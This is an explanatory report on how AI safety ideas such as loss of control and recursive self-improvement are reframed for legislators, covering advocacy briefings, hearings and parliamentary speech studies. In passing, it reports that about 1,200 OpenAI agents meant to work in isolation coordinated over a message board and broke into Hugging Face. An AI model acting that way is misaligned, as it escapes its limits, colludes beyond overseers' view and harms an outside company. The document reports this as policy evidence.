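# How AI safety concepts are put into political terms for legislators

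## The safety concepts, and how an idea reaches a legislature

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Part of the field deals with failures that people already see, such as false answers and biased decisions. Another part deals with the largest harms that researchers can foresee: AI that helps someone kill a great many people, AI that nobody can switch off, and AI that speeds up its own development. Legislators have mostly approached AI through other concerns, which in the United States include jobs, children, electricity bills and the power of large companies. Congressional staff, advocates, lobbyists and campaigners restate the researchers' concepts in terms that a politician can use. Restating the concepts changes them, and the changed versions can end up in law.

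### The concepts

Two of the terms describe how bad an outcome would be. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths. The term has no exact threshold in ordinary use, so lawmakers who write it into statutes attach a number of deaths or a sum of money. Existential risk is a narrower term. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted risks by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (whether the victims can recover), and reserved "existential" for outcomes that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, would not qualify because humanity could eventually recover. Bostrom calls such disasters "endurable", which does not mean acceptable. His list of existential disasters also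 includes futures in which humanity survives but its potential is permanently thwarted.

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses a stricter definition from an international scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which requires that regaining control be impossible or extremely costly. The paper notes that even a permanent loss of control would not necessarily end in extinction.

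Researchers disagree about where loss of control begins. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organization Apollo Research, compared existing definitions and found that they differ over how capable the system must be, whether people have lost control or merely oversight, and whether they could ever recover it. They proposed three degrees. A "deviation" does some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard, though possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as extinction would be. They worry that without an agreed meaning, people will raise false alarms over small incidents and miss real warnings. Car-safety regulators already use the phrase for a vehicle that swings off the driver's intended path, and aviation regulators use it for an aircraft that leaves its flight path. A legislator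 who hears "loss of control" may well picture an accident of that size.

Superintelligence is a level of ability at which AI could "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", in the words of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition for a prohibition. The second "all" matters because systems could pass human experts in cybersecurity and mathematics long before they do so generally, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

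Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same, so each improvement may lead to more. People use the term for very different degrees of this. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies it even where humans still do almost all the work and the gains soon fizzle out. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reserves it for a system that could design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that "we are not there yet". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) says that writers often confuse the term with full automation of AI research and with an "intelligence explosion". That paper uses "intelligence explosion" to mean capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, while Chan and colleagues use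 it to mean years of advances compressed into months or less.

The process has begun in Ord's loose sense of the term. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, according to company figures that Chan and colleagues cite.

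Self-improvement, superintelligence, loss of control and human extinction are separate concepts, and one does not necessarily lead to the next. Self-improvement may stall before it produces superintelligence, a superintelligence may stay under control, and people may contain a system that escapes its limits. Catastrophe can also happen without any of the earlier steps. For example, a terrorist could use a perfectly obedient AI system to design a virus.

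### A small model of self-improvement

Suppose that the research ability of AI systems takes 12 months to double for the first time. The better systems then speed up the next round, so the second doubling takes 0.7 times as long (8.4 months), the third takes 5.9 months, the fourth 4.1. The total time for the first n doublings is

12 × (1 − 0.7ⁿ) / (1 − 0.7) months.

As n grows, 0.7ⁿ shrinks toward zero and the total approaches 12 / (1 − 0.7) = 40 months, so in theory every doubling happens before month 40. If the ratio is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

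| Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for 5 doublings (32-fold) | Time for 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 33 months | 39 months | 40 months |
| 0.9 | 49 months | 78 months | 120 months |
| 1.0 | 60 months | 120 months | none |
| 1.1 | 73 months | 191 months | none |

This is an illustration, not a forecast, and nobody measured the 12 or the 0.7. Researchers have tried to estimate the real ratio, which depends on two opposing effects. A larger and better AI workforce does more research, but good ideas get harder to find and extra researchers duplicate one another's work. Economists express the balance as r, the returns to research effort. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and if it is below 1, progress slows.

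Chan and colleagues averaged central estimates from three subfields of AI research to get a ratio, r, of about 0.76. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then, a year of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. That result assumes that AI does all of the research and that nothing else slows progress. Even under those assumptions, the 90% intervals for r in two of the three subfields reach well below 1. The historical data also come from years when computing power was growing fast, so some of the progress attributed to better software may have come from more computing power, which would make the true r lower. Accounting for other omissions, such as improvements made to a model after its main training, would raise it.

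In the simple model, growth becomes infinite at month 40, the limit in the table. Ord shows that this cannot really happen unless the time for one trip around the feedback loop falls toward zero, however large the gain on each trip. That seems highly unlikely, since training runs alone can take three months or more. So the model must break down by month 40, though progress before then could still be extraordinarily fast.

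Little of this shows early on, which is awkward for a legislator. In every row of the table, the first doubling takes 12 months. The second is complete at month 22.8 with a ratio of 0.9 and at month 25.2 with a ratio of 1.1, yet only the first case is heading for a limit. The argument depends on a feedback rate, which is not a harm that anyone can yet point to. Chan and colleagues judge that the gains from automation have not reached the threshold for an explosion, though they think newer systems are likely close. The companies hold much of the data that would settle the matter.

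### Frames and salience

Political communication researchers use the word "frame" for the way people present such an argument when they want a legislature to act on it. *Selection and Salience (Entman)* reproduces a passage from Robert Entman's account of framing, which is a standard one. In that passage, to frame is to pick out some aspects of reality and make them more prominent in a text, so as to promote a definition of the problem, an explanation of its cause, a moral judgment and a recommended treatment. The moral judgment falls on whoever caused the problem, so for political purposes a frame has four parts: a problem, a cause, a responsible party and a remedy. If a speaker leaves one out, listeners tend to fill it in for themselves.

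Identifying the responsible party is particularly hard with AI. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) draws on 57 interviews with AI professionals and a computer analysis of millions of news articles and social media posts. It found that deciding who is responsible for AI's effects on society was one of four difficulties that led people to adopt one frame over another. If AI professionals struggle with this question, congressional aides with little time to study it probably will too.

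Entman uses "salience" to mean how prominent something is within a text. Public opinion researchers use it to mean how highly people rank an issue among all the issues they care about, which is separate from their opinion on it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, report that around 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI. But in a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. A legislator could reasonably conclude from these results that voters agree with the researchers but will not punish legislators for inaction.

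Trippenbach and colleagues, who want to mobilize the public, focus on proximate harms, meaning harms that are present, specific and easy to connect with one's own life, such as a lost job. A ratio of 0.7 is not that kind of harm, and most people also underestimate exponential growth.

### From idea to law

High salience helps, but it does not produce a law alone. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon described three largely independent streams. In the first, people come to see a condition as a problem government should solve, because a statistic worsens, a disaster strikes or complaints come in about an existing program. In the second, specialists put forward proposals, often for years, and the ones that look workable and affordable survive. The third is politics, meaning elections, the national mood and pressure from organized interests.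 Kingdon argued that major action becomes likely when the three meet, in what he called a policy window. These windows close quickly. "Policy entrepreneurs", his term for people waiting with a proposal, try to attach it to whatever problem has just caught attention.

This explains much about the position of AI safety, which has many proposed policies (Kingdon's second stream) but less evidence of a problem (his first). Chan and colleagues alone propose standardized reports on how far companies have automated their research, external auditors working inside the companies, and limits on how much capabilities may rise in a given period. But while anyone can quote official statistics on electricity prices and unemployment, no public data series tracks the speed of AI self-improvement. The reporting proposal is therefore unusual in Kingdon's terms, because it is a remedy that would also supply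 the missing evidence of the problem. Dramatic events can stand in for statistics. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work on cybersecurity tests in isolation coordinated over a makeshift message board and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Legislators could point to the incident, though it was evidence about control and not about the feedback rate.

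In the US Congress, an idea usually goes to staff first. A legislative aide, who also covers several other subjects, reads the briefing or takes the meeting and decides whether to raise it with the member. The member has to want the bill enough to sponsor it, and will ask what it does for people at home and who will oppose it. Lawyers in the chamber's drafting office then help the aide write the text, and at this stage loose terms need definitions that a court could apply. After the member introduces the bill, it goes to a committee, whose chair decides whether to hold a hearing and a markup, the session in which members amend the text and vote on whether to advance it. Most bills never get past committee. The rest must pass the full chamber, then the other chamber, and normally need the president's signature.

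A bill's framing affects which committee considers it, because committees divide their work by subject. In the Senate, a bill about workplaces tends to go to the labor committee, one about the power grid to the energy committee, and one about monopoly to the Judiciary Committee. There is no obvious committee for a bill about loss of control over AI.

### One claim in four frames

In June 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* that Anthropic planned to take recursive self-improvement to lawmakers in the coming months. Jack Clark of Anthropic had summarized the idea by saying that AI systems might soon be able to "autonomously design, build and train more capable successors". The danger, according to Chan and colleagues, is that "capabilities growth could accelerate far beyond what society can keep up with", and that people could lose control of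 the result.

An aide who had to present these safety concerns as a jobs issue might write, "AI that builds better AI could wipe out whole occupations before workers can retrain, so companies should give early warning and help pay for retraining." A sentence about children might read, "Companies are rushing out new chatbots before anyone knows what they do to kids, so companies should have to test them first." One about electricity bills might read, "Families are paying higher power bills so that tech companies can race to build machines that replace us, and the companies should pay instead." One about corporate power might read, "The first company whose AI can build its own successor may pull so far ahead that no rival, court or Congress can check it, so we need inspectors inside AI companies and antitrust enforcers ready to act."

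| Version | Problem | Cause | Responsible party | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' | People lose control of AI | AI research speeds itself up | Companies automating their research | Reports, audits, limits on pace |
| Jobs | Changed: work disappears too fast | Same | Partly changed: employers may share the blame | Changed: warning and retraining |
| Children | Changed: chatbots harm minors | Changed: hasty product releases | Same companies, as sellers | Changed: tests before release |
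| Electricity bills | Changed: households pay more | Changed: data centers' demand for power | Changed: data center owners, perhaps utilities | Changed: new rules on who pays |
| Corporate power | Changed: a few people escape all checks | Same | Same, narrowed to the leader | Partly changed: audits stay, antitrust joins |

The problem changes in every version, but the cause column is more revealing. The jobs and corporate-power versions keep the feedback loop, and both stay fairly close to the research, since Chan and colleagues list labor market disruption and the erosion of checks on power among the dangers. However, the corporate-power version turns the researchers' fear that nobody will be in control into a warning that somebody will be.

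The other two versions leave out the loop. A rule that companies must test chatbots before children use them could work as intended and still not cover the systems that most concern the researchers, because companies use those internally first. The electricity version is even further from the researchers' concern. Chan and colleagues worry mainly about an explosion driven by software alone, on roughly the computers that already exist. Such an explosion could happen without any new data centers. A law that made data centers scarcer might still slow AI, since Anthropic counts shortages of energy and computing power among the things that could stall progress. But that would be a side effect, and a legislator who had won lower electricity bills would have no reason to ask for anything more.

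## What people who brief legislators report

In the spring of 2023, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, asked 10 to 20 people who worked on AI governance how to raise AI risk with Congress. Most of them had never spoken to a congressional aide, and one prominent figure told him not to go. He went, and his account is one of the few public records of how legislators and their staff react when someone explains AI safety concepts to them in person. Most of the other records come from ControlAI, a campaign group that wants a ban on superintelligence. All of these writers were trying to persuade the legislators and staff they describe.

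### Congressional staff in 2023

In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a researcher who uses the name Orpheus discusses with hath the about 50 to 70 meetings he held with congressional staff in May and June 2023. He mostly met legislative assistants and correspondents, who rank below the chief of staff and the legislative director in a member's office.

Aides thanked Orpheus for answering basic questions, such as what a large language model is and how many companies build the most advanced ones. He had half expected them to say that extinction sounded like science fiction, but many found it plausible that AI could threaten global security, and some said they already worried about something like Skynet, the rogue AI in the *Terminator* films. Most offices still took no action. Their aides were glad that somebody was thinking about the problem but did not expect their own member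 to. About one office in ten was considering introducing a bill of its own or taking a major part in someone else's. Orpheus counted roughly four staffers who both cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help move legislation.

So disbelief was apparently not the main obstacle. But Orpheus points out that his evidence has a large gap, because he typically did not emphasize loss of control, superintelligence or recursive self-improvement. He included them in a longer list of threats and introduced his subject as global security risks from advanced AI. An aide who agreed that AI could threaten global security may have been picturing a cyberattack or a terrorist with a virus. Orpheus's meetings are therefore weak evidence of how Congress would have received the researchers' more distinctive ideas. He would probably emphasize those ideas more if he held the meetings again.

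### Asking legislators to sign

ControlAI was much blunter. It asks UK legislators to sign a statement that contains the word "extinction". Staff and MPs who saw the wording in advance warned that nobody would sign, a reasonable guess given that message tests tend to rank extinction last among AI themes. Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, García Martínez briefed more than 70 members of the Commons, the Lords and the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, as she describes in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025). About 80 to 85% were only somewhat familiar with AI, usually because they had tried ChatGPT for simple tasks such as help with a speech. One in three agreed to back the statement publicly.

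The statement opens by noting that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company chiefs have called for action on extinction risk. It then praises specialized AI for boosting growth and public services, says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. It is easier to sign than it may first look, because signatories affirm that eminent people have warned of extinction, which is a matter of record, and that superintelligence would endanger security, without having to say that extinction is likely.

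The campaign has grown a good deal since then.

| Country | Date of count | Briefings | Public supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | May 2025 | 70+ legislators | 1 in 3 of those briefed |
| UK | February 2026 | 140 first briefings | 100+ |
| UK | May 2026 | 160+ meetings | 125 |
| Canada | November 2026 | 135+ legislators | 40+ |
| US | Mid-2026 | 100+ members of Congress and staff | No figure published |

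The total across these countries and Germany had passed 400 legislators by August 2026, according to ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*. The Canadian figures come from *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (Ishual, 2026). Ishual gave all of the Canadian briefings himself and had met about a third of the country's legislators by then.

In Britain, the share of briefed politicians who went on to sign rose from a third to nearly half. The pitch may have improved, but other things also changed. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, says that the first ten signatures were the hardest to get. After 40 or 50, supporters began introducing colleagues, and constituents were writing in. She also attributes some of the rise to sexualized deepfakes, which made AI harms harder to ignore, and to the visible speed of AI progress.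 She had expected reactions to differ by party, but found that a legislator's background mattered more, such as whether they had a child working in tech.

The American numbers are harder to interpret because ControlAI counts members of Congress and their staff together. By May 2026 its US team had met 18 members, along with staff at more than 90 offices. In Britain, it gave 126 of its 140 first briefings directly to parliamentarians. A convinced congressional aide still has to persuade the member, a step that isn't needed when an MP is briefed directly and can sign on the spot.

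### Borrowed authority

ControlAI's statement cites a one-sentence call for action that Orpheus helped to draft and the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023. The sentence reads, in part, "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and it puts AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

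García Martínez says she starts with a list of people who have warned that AI could cause human extinction. If she makes the claim herself, the listener asks how it could happen, and she has to prove an outlandish claim with no particular standing to make it. If she hands over the list instead, the parliamentarian reads the names and sometimes remarks that even Bill Gates is there. The question then becomes why such people are worried, which gives her an opening to explain how developers train AI systems and why they do not fully understand them.

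The 2023 sentence identifies a problem but not its cause, the responsible party or a specific remedy, which is probably why both company chiefs and their critics could sign it. A briefer has to supply the rest, and ControlAI proposes binding regulation as the remedy.

Some parliamentarians object that the heads of AI companies are hyping their products to attract investors. García Martínez calls this a fair concern. She replies that Hinton left Google to speak freely, that other scientists give the same warning, and that some current and former employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in equity to do so. This is a good answer to the charge that the whole worry is marketing. It is less convincing about the company heads' own signatures, which impress people because the signers seem to be speaking against their own interests. That inference is weaker if warnings also help them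 raise money or influence the rules. People were still raising the question in September 2026, when Global News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* asked what the companies stood to gain from saying that their own systems could endanger humanity.

Citing other people's authority also helps a legislator only up to a point. García Martínez notes that politicians who back a campaign will have to explain why in their own words. They cannot learn from a list of names how anyone could lose control of a computer program.

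### Why the concepts seldom got further

García Martínez calls capacity the main constraint. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom deal with constituents' problems, and some peers have none at all. Congress has more staff but has lost much of its expert help. In *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress*, Noveck told a House subcommittee in December 2025 that committee staffs were about 40% smaller than in 1980, and that expertise at the three agencies that provide Congress with research, audits and budget analysis had shrunk by 45% since the mid-1970s. Meanwhile, Americans send Congress more than 81 million communications a year.

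Congress used to have an agency for subjects like this one. The Office of Technology Assessment, founded in 1972, produced about 750 reports in 23 years before Congress abolished it. It cost $22 million a year when it closed. Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*. A team at the Government Accountability Office took on some of the old agency's work in 2019 and has since grown from 49 people to more than 100, but company briefings fill much of the remaining gap. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Transformer that the team was "better than nothing" but no full replacement.

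All of this makes Congress slow to take up any technical subject. It cannot explain why Congress took up jobs and children but not loss of control, since the same overworked aides handled all three. The remaining causes are more specific to the safety concepts.

**Priorities.** Orpheus describes aides with about a hundred things on their lists, and hiring more aides would not by itself make extinction risk a higher priority. The problem is also too big for one person to do much about, whereas legislators know what to do about a bad bus service. A parliamentarian once stopped García Martínez halfway through an explanation and asked, "Alright, but what can I do about it?"

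**Bill text.** Staff often asked Orpheus whether he had draft legislation. He had ideas for a licensing regime and was working on a response of more than 20 pages to a federal consultation, but he later wished he had brought a bill. The lack of a bill is mostly no longer an obstacle. In September 2026, Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* (2026) reported that dozens of members from both parties were promoting proposals to regulate AI models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious bills on frontier AI by early December.

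**Background knowledge.** In February 2025, an American advocate whom García Martínez quotes met a House member who did not know that people cannot simply read how a large language model works. Two months later, a district office director asked the same advocate for material explaining what a data center is. Gaps like these matter more for loss of control than for most AI issues. Someone who assumes that engineers program each of an AI system's behaviors will expect them to remove the bad ones. One UK parliamentarian thought that a company's board would stop any system that posed unacceptable risks, because "that is what boards are for". Others assumed that an AI would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against its developers.

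People judge AI by what they have used and what they see in the news. Before May 2025, a staffer told García Martínez that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, and not very good ones. AI has improved enormously since then. After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, Luciana Berger, a peer who campaigns with ControlAI, complained that she had to scroll a long way to find any report of it.

Orpheus writes that the culture among safety advocates discouraged him and his peers from being direct. He thought the worry had some basis, because a few people in Washington would lose credibility if they said everything they believed. But legislators can hardly take up ideas they never hear, and some of what looks like political resistance may have been the result of advocates not speaking up. Many researchers also avoid politics altogether. *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* (ethanelasky,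 2026) describes conversations among safety researchers in the San Francisco area that end with someone concluding that more regulation is needed, as if nobody present could influence its content.

These accounts don't show how much each cause contributes. ControlAI's signatures are fairly good evidence that advocates were too cautious about the word "extinction", at least in Britain. They are weaker evidence about Congress in 2023, because Orpheus was speaking there two years earlier and to different people, mostly staff. Advocates still disagree about whether stating the risk plainly works better than reframing it.

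### Comparing the campaign with others

In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, lgonza and a co-author compared the campaign, which had gathered 125 signatures, with eight others in Britain and judged it among the fastest and most efficient. Their evaluation is not fully independent, because they belong to a group that ControlAI staff helped to found and they let ControlAI comment on a draft. They acknowledge the conflict of interest and publish enough figures for readers to redo the calculations for the closest comparisons.

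| Campaign | Supporters | Period | Per year | Parliamentary staff | Per staff member per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | 94 | About 3 | 31 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 | 12 months | 87 | 3–5 | 17–29 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 | 1–2 | 22–45 |
| The Big Ask (climate law) | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | 10–20 | 6–12 |

ControlAI's efficiency is about the same as Zero Hour's, given the uncertainty over how many people Zero Hour employed. The comparison of speed also slightly favors ControlAI, because its total includes 32 members of devolved legislatures, while the People's Pledge counted only MPs. ControlAI's rate falls to about 70 a year if only Westminster is counted. This is still impressive for a group that began with no contacts in Parliament and an issue few politicians had heard of. The other campaigns had advantages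 such as well-connected founders or existing public support.

MPs only had to add their names to a parliamentary motion to support The Big Ask, but the campaign led to the Climate Change Act of 2008. ControlAI's campaign has not led to a law. lgonza says that sign-ups are not policy impact, and that some of ControlAI's supporters might have been persuaded without a briefing.

### The UK amendment

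The campaign came closest to changing the law with an amendment called NC12. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, drafted it with the group's input. He and other MPs proposed it on March 18, 2026, to amend the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, co-sponsored it. The amendment would let a minister order data centers or AI systems to be shut down in an "AI security or operational emergency", a power Computer Weekly called a "kill switch".

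UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) requires such an emergency to involve a compromise of network and information systems that an AI system caused or contributed to, "whether through autonomous or non-autonomous means". The emergency must also make large-scale harm reasonably likely, such as serious disruption of infrastructure or severe harm to human life. The amendment treats loss of control as a kind of security breach, presumably because the bill is about cybersecurity. Its wording is broader than the researchers' concept in one respect, since it covers people who misuse an AI system that follows their instructions. It also seems narrower in another, because an AI that nobody could correct would apparently not qualify if it had not yet compromised a network.

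The amendment would also require a report on possible causes of such emergencies, including superintelligence. Its description of superintelligent AI covers systems able to undermine national security on their own, "escape human oversight" and destabilize international relations (quoted in Andrea, 2026, at ControlAI). Researchers usually define superintelligence by how capable it is, while this description focuses on the damage it could do. That makes it easier for a minister to act on, but it could include a dangerous system that isn't especially intelligent.

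On June 3, Parliament's website still listed no decision on NC12. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) shows that the bill was before a House of Lords committee in late August, so none of it was law yet.

Sobel then introduced a separate bill to ban superintelligence outright. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to support the bill in September 2026, and that the government refused. ControlAI had mostly focused on backbenchers, who in the British system rarely get a bill through if ministers oppose it, while industry had concentrated on ministers. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI.

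### What a signature is worth

Orpheus and García Martínez both warn that politeness hides disagreement. A staffer will not tell a visitor that the meeting was a waste of time. Both therefore look for actions that take the listener some effort, such as introducing a colleague, and a public signature is a better sign of agreement than a compliment. But the rates describe only people who accepted a meeting, often after repeated emails, and these people are probably more curious or more worried about AI than their colleagues. By May 2026, fewer than 50 of the 650 MPs had supported the statement.

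People also sign for their own reasons. Ahmed (2026) interviewed Berger, who leads ControlAI's campaign in the Lords, for *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* Berger speaks of an existential threat, but she began by complaining that Britain depends on American and Chinese models. For her, success would include serious investment in British AI as well as official recognition of superintelligence as a security threat. A minister could give her the investment without doing anything about loss of control.

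Some evidence comes from outside these meetings. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, from the Office of Rep. Min, describes a House roundtable with AI executives and academics where the conversation soon turned to whether AI could dwarf every other challenge facing the country. In *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, Amram (2026) reviewed public statements and counted 42 senators and 120 House members in the incoming Congress who had taken catastrophic risk seriously. Claude did the initial grading, and Amram checked nearly all of the senators' grades but was less thorough with the House.

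## What legislators say in hearings and debates

Unlike those private briefings, hearings and floor debates leave a public record that doesn't depend on an advocate's memory. The record shows how much attention legislators give a subject and which words they use for it, but it shows less about what they privately believe. It misses concerns that go unspoken in public, even in offices like those Orpheus visited, where many aides found catastrophe plausible. Members also play to the audience, and *A Discourse Analysis Framework for Legislative and Social Media Debates* (2024) notes that political scientists have used hearing transcripts to measure grandstanding. A speech doesn't reveal how the speaker will vote or whether it changed anyone else's vote.

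Hearing transcripts can attribute words to legislators that they neither wrote nor spoke. In May 2023, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, held its first hearing on AI oversight. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) prints the opening remarks, on personal data, disinformation and inequality, under Blumenthal's name. He recalled at a later hearing that ChatGPT had written them and that the voice was an imitation of his (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024). A program that used the 2023 transcript to count Blumenthal's words would include these remarks.

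### Six Senate hearings

The subcommittee held six of these hearings in 2023 and 2024. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analyzed all 15 hours, sorting passages of about three lines into themes. Industry witnesses repeatedly expressed three beliefs, which senators often accepted: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that lightly regulated American companies uphold American values against China's. Leach argues that these beliefs suit the industry because the promised benefits make present harms such as scams and discrimination seem worth tolerating, and limiting an unstoppable technology seems pointless.

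Senators seem to drop caveats from claims about both AI's benefits and its dangers, whether or not that helps the industry. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that AI might one day help to cure cancer but that current systems "aren't yet capable" of it. At the second hearing, Senator Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". He also told three witnesses that they all agreed superhuman AI was perhaps a couple of years away, and Yoshua Bengio had to remind him that it could also take a couple of decades.

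The evidence about who influenced whom is thinner. Leach pairs a remark by William Dally of the chipmaker NVIDIA, that the AI genie was out of the bottle, with Senator Cory Booker's use of the same metaphor. But Booker used it at the first hearing and Dally at the third. Senator Chris Coons also worried about Chinese values in AI at the first hearing, while the fullest statement of that theme Leach quotes from industry came at the fifth. The senators could have picked up these ideas from lobbyists or the news, or already held them.

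Leach's count of witnesses is also questionable. Leach describes ten of sixteen participants as industry representatives but writes elsewhere that 21 people testified. The paper's appendix lists eight of the 17 witnesses at the first five hearings under the tech industry alone. The total reaches ten only if it includes Bengio and the professor Gary Marcus, who are both listed under academia as well as industry. Bengio asked for licensing, independent audits and limits on dangerous systems in his opening statement.

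The bigger problem for safety concepts is that Leach coded the hearings alone and was looking for beliefs that favor the industry, so danger is not one of the themes. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has worked on controlling AI for a decade, appears as an example of optimism. He told senators that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that match or exceed people in every relevant way, could be worth at least $14 quadrillion. According to the official record, he immediately added that Alan Turing had expected such machines to take control.

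Leach also says that Blumenthal was unwilling to consider regulation that would slow AI or limit the companies' power, because he thought a pause would never happen. But at the same hearing, Blumenthal proposed licenses for companies developing high-risk AI, so he wanted to regulate the technology even if he thought it couldn't be stopped.

### Talk about work in 33 parliaments

*Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) covers a narrower subject, AI's effects on work, but uses a far larger collection of 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. A keyword search in many languages found 19,411 speeches that might concern AI or automation. Google's language model Gemini 3.1 Pro then picked out 5,317 that connected the technology to work and labeled the threats, opportunities and remedies in each.

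The labels appear to be fairly reliable. The model and the lead human coder agreed on whether a speech was relevant in 97.8% of 538 speeches. Agreement with a second coder fell to 85.8% on 190 speeches chosen to include many hard cases.

Speeches that the search flagged as possibly about AI rose from 1.06% of all speeches in 2023 to 1.70% in early 2026, and the share of these speeches that dealt with work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. When speakers wanted something done, 55.2% of the responses they mentioned were investment and support for adoption, 21.8% were regulation and restriction, 20.6% were training, and only 2.3% were compensation for workers. Parties of the radical left described AI as a threat in about nine of every ten speeches that took a clear view. Conservative, liberal, Christian-democratic and radical-right parties described it as an opportunity in 80–86% of such speeches. They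 often described it as a threat too, since one speech could do both. The United States was among the countries that leaned strongly toward describing AI as an opportunity.

When speakers did describe a threat, 53.1% of the content was about job displacement and income insecurity. Another 19.5% was about control over people at work, for example through surveillance, 14.8% was about falling behind in the AI economy, and 12.5% was about skills gaps. These figures are rougher than the main results because they come from an exploratory step in which a program grouped short English summaries of the speeches. People who fear falling behind want AI to spread faster, so about a seventh of the threat talk could support that.

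The remedies do not match the fears very well. Job loss dominated the threats, but the largest topic within regulation was copyright and the protection of creative work and media, at 36.1%, compared with 27.2% for safeguards against displacement. Copyright law existed long before generative AI and had specialists and an organized industry behind it. Kingdon would have expected people to attach a proposal like that to the new problem.

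None of this shows that legislators worry more about jobs than about catastrophe, because Chueri and Törnberg selected speeches for their connection to work. A speech about human extinction that never mentioned employment would be among the roughly 14,000 they set aside, along with speeches on other AI topics and false hits from the keyword search. They also used only plenary debates in lower houses or single-chamber parliaments, which leaves out committee hearings, the US Senate and the British House of Lords, where some of the plainest talk about superintelligence took place.

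### Counting the safety vocabulary

A better test would be to count how often members said "extinction", "superintelligence" or "AGI" each year, using the Congressional Record or, in Britain, Hansard. Two projects do something fairly similar, but neither counts those words.

For *What Washington says about AGI*, a writer on the forum LessWrong had Claude look up public statements on AI by every member of Congress and another model score them. Roughly 20 members seemed to take AGI seriously. For 151, Claude found no substantial quotes about AI. Concern about AGI had no clear party pattern, but most of the members who seemed most worried about a risk to humanity were Democrats.

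Even the figure of 20 may be too high, because seven of the 21 members the post lists were concerned mostly or only with winning a race against China. The post includes Eric Burlison for saying that AI will likely be "one of the most consequential technology transformations of the century", which does not show that he had heard of AGI. Amram's later review found 162 members who had taken catastrophic risk seriously. The two reviews used different criteria and covered different Congresses, so the difference between their totals does not measure how fast concern grew.

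The British project has a similar problem with comparisons over time. The University of Helsinki's *Exploring parliamentary AI debates with computational text analysis* describes how a researcher grouped sentences about AI by topic. In 1,025 speeches from 2015 to July 2022, the main topics were healthcare, data protection, Brexit and industry. A topic on risk, which covered risks of every kind, appeared only in a second set of 501 speeches from December 2022 to April 2024. The first set included any speech that mentioned AI, while the second came only from debates with AI in the title, where members had more time to discuss risks. Interest in risk probably did grow as well, since Britain hosted an AI Safety Summit in November 2023.

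Politicians may leave much of this discussion to other people. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) found that politicians wrote 14 of 74 opinion pieces about AI in Swedish newspapers, and academics wrote 31.

### A safety researcher before the Senate

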